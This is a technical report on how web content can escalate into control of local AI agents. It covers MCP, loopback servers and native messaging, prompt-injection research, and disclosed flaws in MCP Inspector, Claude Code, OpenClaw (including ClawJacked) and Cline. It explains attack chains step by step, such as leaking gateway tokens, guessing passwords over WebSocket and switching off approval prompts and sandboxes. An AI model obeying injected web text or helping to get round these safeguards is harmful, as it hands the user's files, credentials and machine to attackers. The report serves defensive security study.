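# Privilege escalation from web-facing AI agents to local agents

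## Agents, privileges and trust boundaries on one computer

Privilege escalation from web-facing AI agents to local agents occurs when someone who controls only web content, such as a page or a comment on a public bug tracker, causes an AI program on another person's computer to run commands, open files or use passwords. The less privileged side is a web-facing surface, which is any part of an agent system that takes in content or commands from the web, such as a browser assistant, a browser extension or a bot that sorts incoming bug reports. The more privileged side is a local agent, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read files, run commands or use stored credentials. A single flaw is rarely enough for an attacker to get from one to the other, so security researchers describe a chain of weaknesses, each insufficient alone. They use the term trust boundaries for the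 points where a system should check a request before obeying it.

### What a local agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model reads a goal in ordinary language, picks an action, reads the result and picks the next one. A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that turns this text into actions. It assembles the model's context (everything the model reads at a given step), runs its tools and asks the user for approvals. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this layer the runtime and divide it into parts that build the prompt, parse the model's reply, dispatch tool calls, load third-party add-ons, write to memory, open network connections and check permissions. They argue that an agent can be unsafe even if its model behaves well, for example when the parser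 drops the model's refusal or a permission check runs only after the action.

These bugs would be ordinary in an ordinary program, but they are serious here because of the rights the agent holds. Without added limits, a local agent such as OpenClaw has the full rights of the person who launched it, because operating systems mostly grant rights to user accounts and a program inherits the rights of the account that starts it. Zhang and colleagues add that every stage of the harness holds those same rights, so nothing inside the harness keeps a fault in one part from affecting the rest. Some products restrict the agent with a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and networks a process can reach, or with approval prompts, which ask the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it.

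Agents get many of their abilities from tool servers, programs that offer functions such as file access or database queries. Agents usually connect to these servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, describes MCP as a shared contract that replaces a custom integration for every tool. Claude Desktop and the code editors Cursor and VS Code follow the same client specification. MCP's official architecture document calls the application that the user runs the host. The host creates clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server. A server may be a process on the same computer or a remote service.

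The document also states that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another, and it makes the host responsible for enforcing this isolation and user consent. The standard therefore specifies how messages travel, but the security boundary depends on each host's implementation. The host keeps the full conversation, so text from a server that fetches public web pages and text from a server that manages private files can end up in the same model's context.

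### What a browser tab may do

A browser tab has almost none of these rights. Browsers run scripts from any site the user opens, including hostile ones, so browser makers confine that code. A script in a page cannot, on its own, read the user's documents or start a program. Browsers also separate sites by origin, which is the scheme, host and port a page came from. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, treats each origin as a protection domain. The encrypted and unencrypted versions of a site count as different origins, since otherwise someone tampering with the unencrypted connection could access the encrypted pages.

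The rules that follow from this are called the same-origin policy. According to *Same Origin Policy*, a wiki page from W3C, the web's main standards body, they are meant to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. The policy doesn't protect resources within the same origin from each other. A script that a page imports from elsewhere runs with the page's full authority. Barth warns against granting a privilege to one resource but not to another in the same origin, because the second can usually obtain it anyway.

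The same-origin policy generally prevents a page from reading another origin's replies but allows it to send requests there. W3C explains that following a link is itself a request to another site, so a ban on sending would abolish hyperlinks. Allowing these requests makes possible a family of attacks known as cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request that the receiving site then carries out.

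Programs on one computer can reach each other through a network address called loopback, or localhost. Traffic to it never leaves the machine, and other computers cannot connect to a service that listens only there. But the browser also runs on that machine, and it runs scripts written by strangers. When one of those scripts connects to loopback, the connection comes from the local computer like any other. A developer may easily overlook this and assume that every loopback caller is the user, or at least a program the user chose to run.

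A web page cannot read the answer to an ordinary request it sends to a local server, but a WebSocket removes that limit. A WebSocket is a lasting two-way connection between a page and a server, designed for uses such as chat and games, where both sides need to send messages at any time. Invicti's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* notes that browsers let scripts open these connections without applying the same-origin policy, which leaves the server to decide which pages may connect. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011) requires the browser to state the page's origin in its opening request, and advises any server meant only for certain sites to check that origin and refuse those it does not expect. A local server that skips this check is in effect open to every page the user visits.

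Checking the origin is necessary but not sufficient. It keeps out pages from unapproved origins because a page's script cannot forge the origin that the browser reports. A program outside the browser can claim any origin, as Fette and Melnikov state, so the check does not prove who is calling. The server needs some form of authentication for that, and the standard prescribes none, leaving developers to choose from the methods that ordinary web servers use.

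### Prompt injection

An attacker can sometimes exploit a local agent without connecting to it, if the agent reads something the attacker wrote. Prompt injection is text that an AI model reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text where the system will find it. This form matters most for agents that browse. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says browsing agents are so exposed because any page, embedded document or advertisement may carry instructions, and because an agent that follows them can click, fill in forms and download files.

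Software cannot protect a language model simply by marking untrusted text as untrusted, because the model may still follow instructions in that text. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases, SQL injection, in which a website visitor types a fragment of database language into a form and the database executes it. They used parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, whereas natural language has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model predicts the next token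 (a word or fragment of one) from all the text so far, and that nothing in that operation treats an instruction differently from a quotation.

Harnesses label the text they pass on, using markers to separate the user's words from, for example, a tool's output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise, from the model's internal activity alone, which label a passage carried. When they applied the classifiers to text whose style and label disagreed, they found that models represented the text according to its style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time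 where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This is only a correlation, but it is strong and fits the view that labels alone will not stop such attacks.

Newer models resist prompt injection far better than older ones. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that this was where Claude Opus 5 made its largest safety gains as an agent. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against the model in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software. The article also reports a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. According to OpenAI figures cited in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and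 97.13% of attempts hidden in outside content.

How reassuring this is depends on the use. Zero successes in 129 trials are compatible with a true success rate of around 2%, even if the scenarios are treated as a random sample of attacks, which real attackers would not provide. An attacker who publishes a page can also try again on every agent that visits. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. The Opus 5 figures came a month later and make the problem look smaller, but a 2% failure rate is high for a security control. Designers still have to consider what happens when an attack succeeds, and David C suggests assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools.

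### Confused deputies and least privilege

In computer security, this kind of failure is called the confused deputy problem, in which a program is led to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler there, a program that translates source code, wrote debugging information to whatever file the user named and recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory. To let it write the statistics, Hardy and colleagues had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote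 the bills.

Hardy could not trace the fault to any one line of code. The routine that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone added the licence. Checking file names would not have helped much either, since users had good reasons to name files in other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its licence and its user, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy favoured capabilities as the remedy. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A user with no right to access the billing records would have had no capability for those records to pass to the compiler.

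A local agent that reads web content is in the position of Hardy's compiler, holding the user's authority while processing a stranger's text. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that programmers can repair the classical kind but can only reduce the risk from this one. Hardy's compiler was repairable because it already had separate routines for its two outputs and lacked only a way to specify to the operating system which authority applied, whereas a language model doesn't reliably separate the user's instructions from the text it reads.

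In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A program with few privileges does little damage when it errs, and investigators have fewer programs and users to check when a privilege is misused. Their principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and therefore a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. A loopback server that does not authenticate its callers fails to meet this requirement, as does a harness that relies on the model to determine who wrote the text it is reading.

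Least privilege is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent than to a compiler, because the agent's job changes with every request. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) base their analysis in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* on this principle, but concede that the minimal set of actions for a task is often unknown in advance. Users who want an agent to handle any task tend to grant it full access.

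### Privilege escalation and its records

Privilege escalation, in the sense that fits all these cases, is causing an action that the party who caused it was not permitted to take. In textbook examples, a user exploits a bug to gain an administrator's powers (vertical escalation) or another user's files (horizontal escalation). Ji and colleagues also describe confused deputies on Android phones, where an app without location permission gets the phone's location through the system's settings app. Their own definition for agents is wider and covers any action beyond what the user's task requires. The definition used here refers to the party who caused the action because a hijacked local agent may never exceed its own rights. When it opens a file that the user's account may open, the operating system detects no violation, and the violation can be identified only by considering who caused the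 action.

Public reports of such flaws often give a CVE number and a CVSS score. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one publicly disclosed flaw by a year and a serial number. For example, CVE-2025-32711 is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that, as Cross recounts, let an indirect injection extract data without any action by the user. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, with 7.0 and above counting as high and 9.0 and above as critical. Assessors base the score on factors such as whether someone can attack over a network, what rights the attacker needs beforehand, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much harm follows.

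Neither system suits chains well. CVSS rates flaws one at a time, so two flaws with moderate scores can be severe in combination, and it measures how bad a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it. A weakness that the vendor regards as intended behaviour may never get a CVE number. Raw counts also mislead. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw alone, but that number reflects how many people have examined a popular open project as well as how many mistakes its code contained.

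Whoever writes a web page starts with control over one origin, inside a browser built to contain it. A local agent on the same computer has the user's authority. This report examines how control of a web page can lead to control of the machine.

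## How browser assistants, tool servers and editor plugins connect to local agents

A coding agent in a terminal can change files, and a browser assistant can use the websites where the user is logged in, but neither can do the other's job. Many tasks require both abilities, so vendors connect the two. Current products do this in five ways: servers on loopback, the browser's native messaging feature, tool servers that the agent's harness starts, relays through the vendor's cloud, and files that several agents read. These differ in which program calls which, how the receiving program recognises its caller, and whose permissions the resulting action uses. The program that opens a connection is often not the one that later sends commands over it.

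### Servers on loopback

OpenClaw is built around a process called the gateway, which runs continuously, with one per computer. According to OpenClaw's architecture overview, the gateway holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other messaging services, and takes requests from OpenClaw's own clients, such as the desktop app, the command-line program and the web dashboard. These clients connect to it over a WebSocket, by default only on loopback. The same server accepts connections from nodes, which are phones or computers that offer the agent functions such as a camera, location or the ability to run commands. The node opens the connection, but the gateway then sends it instructions, so a laptop that joins as a node may run commands chosen by an agent on another machine.

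A caller normally has to present a shared secret (a token or password) to OpenClaw's gateway, even when it connects locally. It also signs a challenge from the gateway with its own cryptographic key. The user must approve each new key, a step called pairing, but the gateway can automatically approve keys from callers on the same computer. This spares users a prompt every time they open one of their own programs. The exception assumes that a local caller is one of those programs, but a script in a browser tab is also a local caller. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes how any website could exploit that assumption until a fix in February 2026.

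A caller that passes these checks faces few others. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats the caller as trusted for the whole gateway and counts its actions on paired nodes as the operator's own. By default, the agent runs commands on the gateway's computer and on nodes without an approval prompt, which the project calls "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". OpenClaw does require administrator rights to approve a node that can run commands. Each node also applies its own approval rules, but according to OpenClaw's guide to remote nodes, these initially allow every command without asking. An administrator can also issue a single-use setup link, valid for ten minutes, that approves a device and its first set of commands in advance.

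Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal, has a VS Code extension in which the editor runs the server and the agent calls it. Claude Almanac's *IDE Integrations*, a third-party copy of the documentation, describes a small MCP server on loopback. The command-line agent connects to it automatically to show proposed changes in the editor and read the text the user has selected. Only two of the server's tools are available to the model. One fetches the editor's error messages, and the other runs Python code in the notebook the user has open.

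The extension generates a new token each time it starts. According to SkillsMP, another third-party copy, the token is stored in a file that only the user's account can read. A web page cannot open that file, so finding the server would not be enough to use it. But any program running under the user's account can read the token, so the server cannot use it to distinguish one such program from another.

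### Native messaging

Native messaging is Chrome's official way for a browser extension to reach a local program, since an extension cannot start one on its own. According to Google, the program, called a native messaging host, registers by saving a small file that gives its location and lists the extensions allowed to contact it. When one of these extensions requests a connection, Chrome starts the host as a separate process outside the browser's sandbox and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the text channels that every program has. The host needs no network address, so a web page cannot connect to it.

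Chrome checks which extension is calling, but this check doesn't establish why the extension sent the message. If a web page can influence what an approved extension sends, the host receives a request that looks legitimate.

OpenClaw deliberately limits what its host does. According to OpenClaw's *Chrome extension*, the extension opens the native channel for one request, usually to fetch a pairing secret, and then disconnects. All other traffic goes over a WebSocket to the gateway or to a relay on the same computer. The host compares the caller with the exact entries in its registration, rejects messages with missing or extra fields, and never accepts a program path or a credential from the extension. In the current version of the WebSocket protocol, both sides prove that they know the secret without sending it, so a rogue program that occupied the relay's address could not collect it. A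 development copy of the extension can pass the identity check because Chrome can give it the same identity as the official one. OpenClaw tells users to load only copies they trust.

Once connected, the agent controls tabs in the user's own signed-in browser. According to the release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, it could access only tabs the user chose to share. According to the October documentation, new automatic pairings expose every ordinary tab in the browser profile except those the user has paused, while older pairings keep their existing setting. Two people with the same version installed may therefore expose quite different sets of tabs, depending on when they first paired.

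Claude Code also registers a native messaging host when the user first turns on its browser link. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome* describes how the agent opens tabs, clicks, types and reads pages with the user's existing logins. The Claude in Chrome extension and the agent must be signed in to the same account and organisation. The page lists a blocked connection to an Anthropic server as one cause of failure, so the link seems to rely on Anthropic's cloud as well as the local channel.

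Users set permissions for each site in the browser extension. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve actions in place of the user. When it approves a browser action, the extension skips its own check of the site, unless the user's rules deny at least one site outright. The classifier can therefore be the only check on a browser action.

Pluto Security reverse-engineered the Mac version of Claude Desktop and found that it reaches the same extension through native messaging. The extension puts the agent's tabs in their own group, which makes them easy to watch, but they still share cookies with the rest of the browser profile.

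### Tool servers as child processes

Local MCP servers commonly work like native messaging hosts, except that the harness launches them instead of the browser. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts the server with a command from its configuration, passes it any environment variables the user has specified, and stops it when the session ends. The two exchange messages over standard input and output. The server does not authenticate its caller, and there is little need for it to, because the process that started it is at the other end of the channel. A web page cannot contact such a server directly.

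The configuration becomes the weak point, because anyone who can add an entry to it can choose a program to run on the computer with the user's rights. This happens before the model has taken any action. Each call also reaches the server from the same harness, so a server with no other information cannot distinguish an action the user asked for from one that a web page led the model to take.

A tool server's reach also depends on where it runs. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes Cowork, the part of the Claude apps that carries out longer tasks with files and other software. When a Cowork session runs on the user's device, shell commands and code that Claude writes run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the real one. Tool servers that come with plugins run outside it, on the real machine, as do the loop that directs the agent and the agent's file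 access. For those parts, Anthropic relies on permission checks within the application. A plugin's tool server can therefore have wider access than the code the agent writes. Companies that manage their employees' devices can switch local tool servers off.

### Relays through the vendor's cloud

Most Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers instead of the user's device. This was the default by autumn 2026, with each session in a temporary sandbox that Anthropic destroys afterwards. Sessions can still run locally on existing desktop installations, but on the individual plans (Pro and Max) this applies only to tasks that the user started on the device before 6 October 2026. Anthropic is also merging Cowork with ordinary chat on those plans, and tasks in the merged version always run in the cloud.

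The sandbox cannot reach private network addresses, so a cloud session that needs something on the user's computer sends the request through Anthropic to the Claude Desktop app there. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists local files, local tool servers, the browser (through Claude in Chrome), and the mouse, keyboard and screen as reachable this way. The app limits file access to folders the user has connected and checks each local tool call against the user's permissions. If the app is closed, the session cannot reach the computer. The folder limit covers only the file tools, so an organisation that wants nothing else exposed has to disable local tool servers too.

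In this arrangement, the caller is an agent elsewhere, and the user's signed-in account identifies it. The same account now connects the browser assistant to the desktop. Anthropic's announcement, *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, explains that side-panel conversations used to be separate from those in the other Claude apps, and that the panel now runs a Cowork session that the user can continue on any device. In Anthropic's example, Claude collects invoice amounts from several suppliers' websites, and the user then opens the session in the desktop app to add files from the computer. This is useful, but it also brings text from other people's web pages and access to local files into one conversation.

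Anthropic names prompt injection as the main risk of its browser extension. When the user lets Claude act without asking, a separate check compares consequential actions, such as sending a message or downloading a file, with the original request and blocks those that don't match. Anthropic does not claim that this check eliminates the risk.

Claude Code's Remote Control lets a user direct a session on their own machine from a phone or a browser on another computer. The session keeps its usual access to local files, tool servers and project settings. According to Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control*, the local process only makes outgoing connections. It checks Anthropic's servers for work and uses several short-lived credentials, each for a single purpose. Because it opens no port to incoming connections, it doesn't have to determine whether a caller on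 the same computer is a program or a web page, as OpenClaw's gateway does. But anyone who controls the signed-in account can direct an agent with access to the user's files. Business customers have to enable the feature first, and newer Anthropic documentation mentions that an organisation can require Trusted Devices.

Dispatch similarly lets a message from the user's phone start a task in Claude Desktop. Pluto Security found that, in the version that ran locally, the message went through Anthropic's servers to the desktop app, where a permanent parent agent started a child agent for the task. The child could not read other sessions or start further agents, which limited the damage it could do.

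The local logs did not record whether a command came from the phone or the desktop. Anthropic's servers may well keep that information, but someone investigating only the computer would not have it. Requests for folder access appeared on the phone with the folder's name but little about what the agent meant to do there. Pluto Security counted five such requests in one session and warns that people who see many approval prompts get used to agreeing.

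### Files that several agents read

One agent can also affect another without calling it, by writing a file that the other later reads and acts on. The only evidence of who wrote the file is its location and which accounts have permission to change it.

Claude Code's editor extension and command-line agent share plugins. Anthropic says that a plugin added in one is available in the other, and that a settings file inside a project can turn a plugin on for everyone who works on that project. Because users download this file along with the project, Anthropic limits what the file can do. For example, it cannot turn on the connection to Chrome, because a downloaded repository "must not be able to connect Claude to your browser". Similarly, clicking a link that offers a plugin opens the installation dialog in the editor, but nothing is installed until the user chooses where the plugin should apply.

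OpenClaw treats anyone who can change the gateway's configuration files as a trusted operator, but it does not extend that trust to the model. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, records a high-severity flaw in the guard meant to stop the agent from changing protected settings. The guard used a list of forbidden changes, which the fix replaced with a short list of permitted ones. OpenClaw can enforce this limit when the agent asks the gateway for a change. File permissions cannot separate the user from an unsandboxed agent, because both use the same operating system account.

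By default, any OpenClaw agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can read and search the conversations of every other agent on the gateway, and can send messages into them. A sandboxed agent cannot do this, but those agents can still read its conversations. One agent may therefore read text that another took from the web.

### An audit of the receiving software

All these connections end in a harness that has to check what it receives. Zhang and colleagues examined the harness code in OpenClaw. They downloaded all 602 security advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, then excluded 130 for which they could not recover the fix and 26 with no code that their tools could scan. For each of the remaining 446, they obtained the affected files from before the fix. In the advisories, 12 of these flaws are rated critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. They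 did not test Nanobot or PicoClaw, which they mention as similar agents.

The largest class was authorisation bypass, in which a caller can do something it has no permission to do, with 77 advisories. Path traversal, in which a request reaches files outside the intended folder, accounted for 31, and command injection, in which input becomes part of a command, for 30. Zhang and colleagues sorted the flaws by severity and type but give no totals for the separate stages of the harness. Their detection rules offer a rough substitute. Of 44 rules for the code scanner Semgrep, 14 concern permissions and isolation, 13 concern network communication and only 3 concern the handling of prompts. Each rule matches a pattern in code, so these figures show the variety of mistakes rather than their frequency.

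The rules were written from the 229 advisories published before April and tested on the 217 that followed. Semgrep's standard rules caught 21.7% of the later flaws, and those of a second scanner, CodeQL, caught 13.8%. Adding the new rules raised these figures to 66.8% and 75.1%. The scoring was generous, because any warning in any file the repair touched counted as a success. On OpenClaw's code as of June, the two scanners together produced more than 7,000 warnings. A reviewer checked 50 and found that 6 matched the weakness the rule described. Auditors can use the rules to decide where to start reading, but cannot yet use them to count the remaining flaws reliably.

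The audit concludes from OpenClaw's architecture, not from these counts, that all parts of the harness share the same rights, with no internal privilege boundary. OpenClaw's maintainers describe the product similarly. They recognise one trust boundary per gateway and advise people who do not trust each other to run separate gateways, preferably under separate accounts or on separate machines. They also close reports of harm from prompt injection if no authentication, policy or sandbox control was bypassed. The 446 advisories are therefore likely to leave out many cases in which text from a web page leads the agent to use rights it already has.

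### What each connection assumes

In every row of the table, the resulting action runs with the user's permissions unless a sandbox, a folder limit or an approval prompt restricts them.

| Connection | Who calls whom | What identifies the caller | Assumption about the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback server: OpenClaw's gateway | Clients and nodes call the gateway, which then sends orders to the nodes | A shared secret and a device key, which the gateway can approve automatically on the same computer | A caller on this computer is the user's own program |
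| Loopback server: Claude Code's editor extension | The agent calls the editor | A token in a file that only the user's account can read | Any program that can read the file works for the user |
| Native messaging | An extension calls a local program through the browser | The extension's identity, which the browser checks | An approved extension sends only what the user wants |
| Tool server as child process | The harness calls a program it has started | Possession of the other end of the channel | The user approved both the configuration and the request behind each call |
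| Cloud relay | A cloud session or remote device calls the desktop app or local agent | The signed-in account, in some organisations also an enrolled device | Whoever uses the account is the user |
| Shared file | One program writes and another reads later | The file's location and write permissions | Anyone able to write the file may instruct its reader |

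## Web pages that reach local agents through loopback

Several makers of AI tools treated a connection from the same computer as proof that the caller was the user's own program, and left out checks they would have put on a server open to a network. But scripts on web pages open in the browser also connect from that computer. Between June 2025 and July 2026, researchers and vendors disclosed at least seven flaws of this kind in software from Anthropic, OpenClaw, Cline and Microsoft.

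Some of the servers neither checked the origin of a connection nor required a secret, and others had a gap in one of these checks. All the evidence comes from laboratory demonstrations in which researchers attacked test machines, and none of the researchers reported a victim.

### Two Anthropic tools in 2025

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's program for testing tool servers. The developer works in a web page, and a local process called the proxy starts the tool server and relays messages to it. In *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (2025), Lumelsky of the security firm Oligo reports that the proxy did not authenticate its callers. (RCE stands for remote code execution, in which an outsider runs programs on someone else's machine.) Because the proxy starts programs, any caller could tell it which program to run. The attack required the victim to open a hostile web page while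 the Inspector was running. Many developers would have had it running without thinking about it, because a standard step in the official quickstart guide launched it in the background.

The proxy acted on ordinary web requests, so the attack did not need a WebSocket. An attacker could start a program without reading the replies. Lumelsky relied on a long-standing weakness in how browsers treat one special network address, and also used DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain name changes to point at the victim's computer. In the demonstration, a script on a public web page ran a command on the machine that hosted the Inspector. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, has a CVSS score of 9.4.

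Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1, which requires a session token by default and checks the host and origin of each request. Lumelsky notes that Jupyter, a widely used program for interactive notebooks, protects its local server with the same kind of token. Several people seem to have found the flaw independently. When Oligo reported it in April 2025, Anthropic replied that another researcher had already reported it on 26 March. Tenable, a rival security firm, also claims the discovery and complains that some reports didn't mention the firm.

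The fix came out on 13 June 2025. Ten days later, according to OSV's *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025), Anthropic published an advisory for a similar flaw in Claude Code's editor extensions, CVE-2025-52882. The extension ran a WebSocket server on loopback that accepted any connection. The server's port changed each time, but this gave little protection because a script could search for it. The victim only had to visit a malicious page while the extension was running.

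Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) describes a working demonstration in which a website read a file that the researchers had placed on the test machine. Datadog withheld the code. A real attacker could have read stored cloud credentials the same way. Datadog also lists running code in notebooks as a possible effect, but the advisory text in Debian's *CVE-2025-52882* limits this to cases where the user has a Jupyter notebook open and accepts malicious input, so file theft was the main danger.

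The flaw affected the extension for VS Code and its derivatives from version 0.2.116, and the JetBrains plugin from 0.1.1 to 0.1.8. Version 1.0.24 of the VS Code extension added the token that Claude Code's command-line agent now reads from a protected file before connecting. Anthropic withdrew the vulnerable versions from the extension stores.

### OpenClaw's one-click flaw

OpenClaw's gateway required a secret token, so an attacker had to obtain it first. CVE-2026-25253 exposed the token through OpenClaw's web dashboard, which stores it in the browser. In versions before 2026.1.29, the dashboard accepted a gateway address from a link, immediately connected to it and sent the token. A crafted link could therefore send the token to an attacker's server. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes how the company's automated code auditor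 found the leak by following data through three parts of the program, each harmless on its own.

The token alone was of little use against most installations, because an outsider cannot connect to a gateway that listens only on loopback. A depthfirst researcher then found that the gateway did not check the origin of WebSocket connections, so a script on the attacker's page could connect from the victim's browser and present the stolen token. For this reason, GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) counts even loopback-only gateways as exploitable.

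The token also gave administrator rights, including the right to change the agent's safety settings. According to depthfirst, OpenClaw at the time asked the user by default before running dangerous commands, and users could also confine commands to a sandbox. The demonstration switched off both protections through the gateway's interface and then ran a command directly on the computer. The victim did nothing after opening the page. Neither protection had a bug. OpenClaw had designed them to restrain a misbehaving agent, so they did not stop someone who held the operator's credential.

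OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, published an advisory. The fixed version, 2026.1.29, was released on 30 January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). The dashboard now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting. depthfirst also advises users to replace any token that may have leaked, because updating does not revoke a stolen token.

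On 3 February, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rated the flaw's exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept) in the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). This means a demonstration was public but CISA had no evidence of attacks. The rating came two days after depthfirst published, so it does not rule out later attacks.

### ClawJacked

The confirmation step stopped the dashboard from giving away the token, but web pages could still contact the gateway. On 26 February 2026, Oasis Security disclosed another attack, widely known as ClawJacked, that required no stolen token. It worked against password-protected gateways. A script on a web page connected to the gateway, guessed the password and registered itself as a trusted device.

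OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), which reproduces OpenClaw's own advisory, attributes this to three gaps. The gateway checked the origin of connections from its dashboard but not from some other types of client. It limited failed password attempts, except over loopback. It also silently approved new devices that connected from the same computer. A developer could defend each gap as a convenience for the user's own programs, but together they let a web page guess passwords without limit and then register permanently as a device.

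In Oasis's laboratory, a script in a browser guessed hundreds of passwords per second. At 500 a second, trying 100,000 common passwords takes a little over three minutes. A random string of 20 lowercase letters and digits has about 10³¹ possible values, and the same script would need far longer than the age of the universe to try them all. The attack therefore did not threaten people who used OpenClaw's long random token instead of a password they had chosen.

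Oasis wrote that "any website" could take over the agent, and judged the result equivalent to compromise of the whole workstation. OpenClaw called the flaw serious but conditional. Each description fits part of the attack chain. After guessing the password, the researchers had administrator access and could give the agent orders, copy the gateway's configuration, list the connected devices and read the logs. But the attack worked only in password mode with a weak password, conditions that the headline left out. Neither account includes an estimate of how many users met them.

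The severity scores differ for a related reason. The advisory scores 7.5 (high) under CVSS version 3 and 5.7 (medium) under version 4. For the version 3 score, the assessors classified the flaw as one that an attacker can exploit over a network without prior privileges. For version 4, they classified it as a local attack by someone who already has some privileges. A web page that acts through the victim's browser fits neither category well, because the attacker is remote but the connection is local.

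OpenClaw released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of the report. The gateway now checks the origin of all direct browser connections and limits failed guesses from browsers, even on loopback. The only browser client it still approves silently is OpenClaw's own dashboard. Before the fix, the gateway did not log failed local guesses, so users will probably find no record of earlier attempts on their machines.

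### Two OpenClaw flaws under one number

Many reports treat ClawJacked and CVE-2026-25253 as the same flaw. For example, Rootshell's *OpenClaw's Local Agent Flaw (CVE-2026-25253) Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Your AI Assistant* (2026) describes ClawJacked, Oasis's password-guessing attack, but labels it CVE-2026-25253, which is the identifier for the link flaw.

Official records show that ClawJacked and CVE-2026-25253 are distinct. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a token being sent to an address taken from a link and does not mention passwords. ClawJacked has a separate entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026), which cites OpenClaw's advisory on Oasis's finding and classifies the weakness as a failure to limit authentication attempts. The dates also suggest that the two are distinct, because a document from MITRE (2026), a US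 research non-profit, had linked CVE-2026-25253 to the one-click attack by 9 February, more than two weeks before Oasis published.

ClawJacked and CVE-2026-25253 are easy to confuse because in both attacks a website reaches the OpenClaw gateway through a WebSocket. ClawJacked also had no entry in the database until 19 March, three weeks after its disclosure, so reporters who looked for a number before then would have found only the older one. The mistake matters because the fixes are in different versions. Someone who installed 2026.1.29 to fix CVE-2026-25253 was still vulnerable to ClawJacked if they used a weak password.

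### Cline's Kanban server

Cline is an open-source coding agent with a web-based Kanban board where developers create tasks, assign them to agents and follow the results. Cline's command-line program starts a local server for the board, so a developer may be running the server without having asked for it. In *Cross the Cline* (2026), Layani of Oasis Security reports that this server accepted WebSocket connections from any web page without checking the origin or requiring a secret. The flaw is CVE-2026-44211, with a CVSS score of 9.7 according to Oasis and 9.6 in the public databases.

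Any page the developer visited while the board was running could receive a summary of the workspace, including file locations, task descriptions, branch names and conversations with the agent. The server kept sending updates as work went on. While an agent was working on a task, the page could also use identifiers from these updates to select that agent and type into its terminal or end the task.

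The agent received the typed text through the same channel as the developer's own input, so better resistance to prompt injection would have done little. Approval prompts could have helped, but Cline let the agent run commands without them by default, according to Layani's technical report *Hijacking the Agent* (2026). Layani advises turning that default off.

Oasis demonstrated the whole attack chain in Firefox, Chrome and Arc. CISA gave this flaw the same proof-of-concept rating in June. Real attacks would be hard to find, however, because the server did not log where connections came from and the injected text appeared in the terminal among the developer's own. Security software on the computer would detect the agent starting a process, but coding agents do that routinely.

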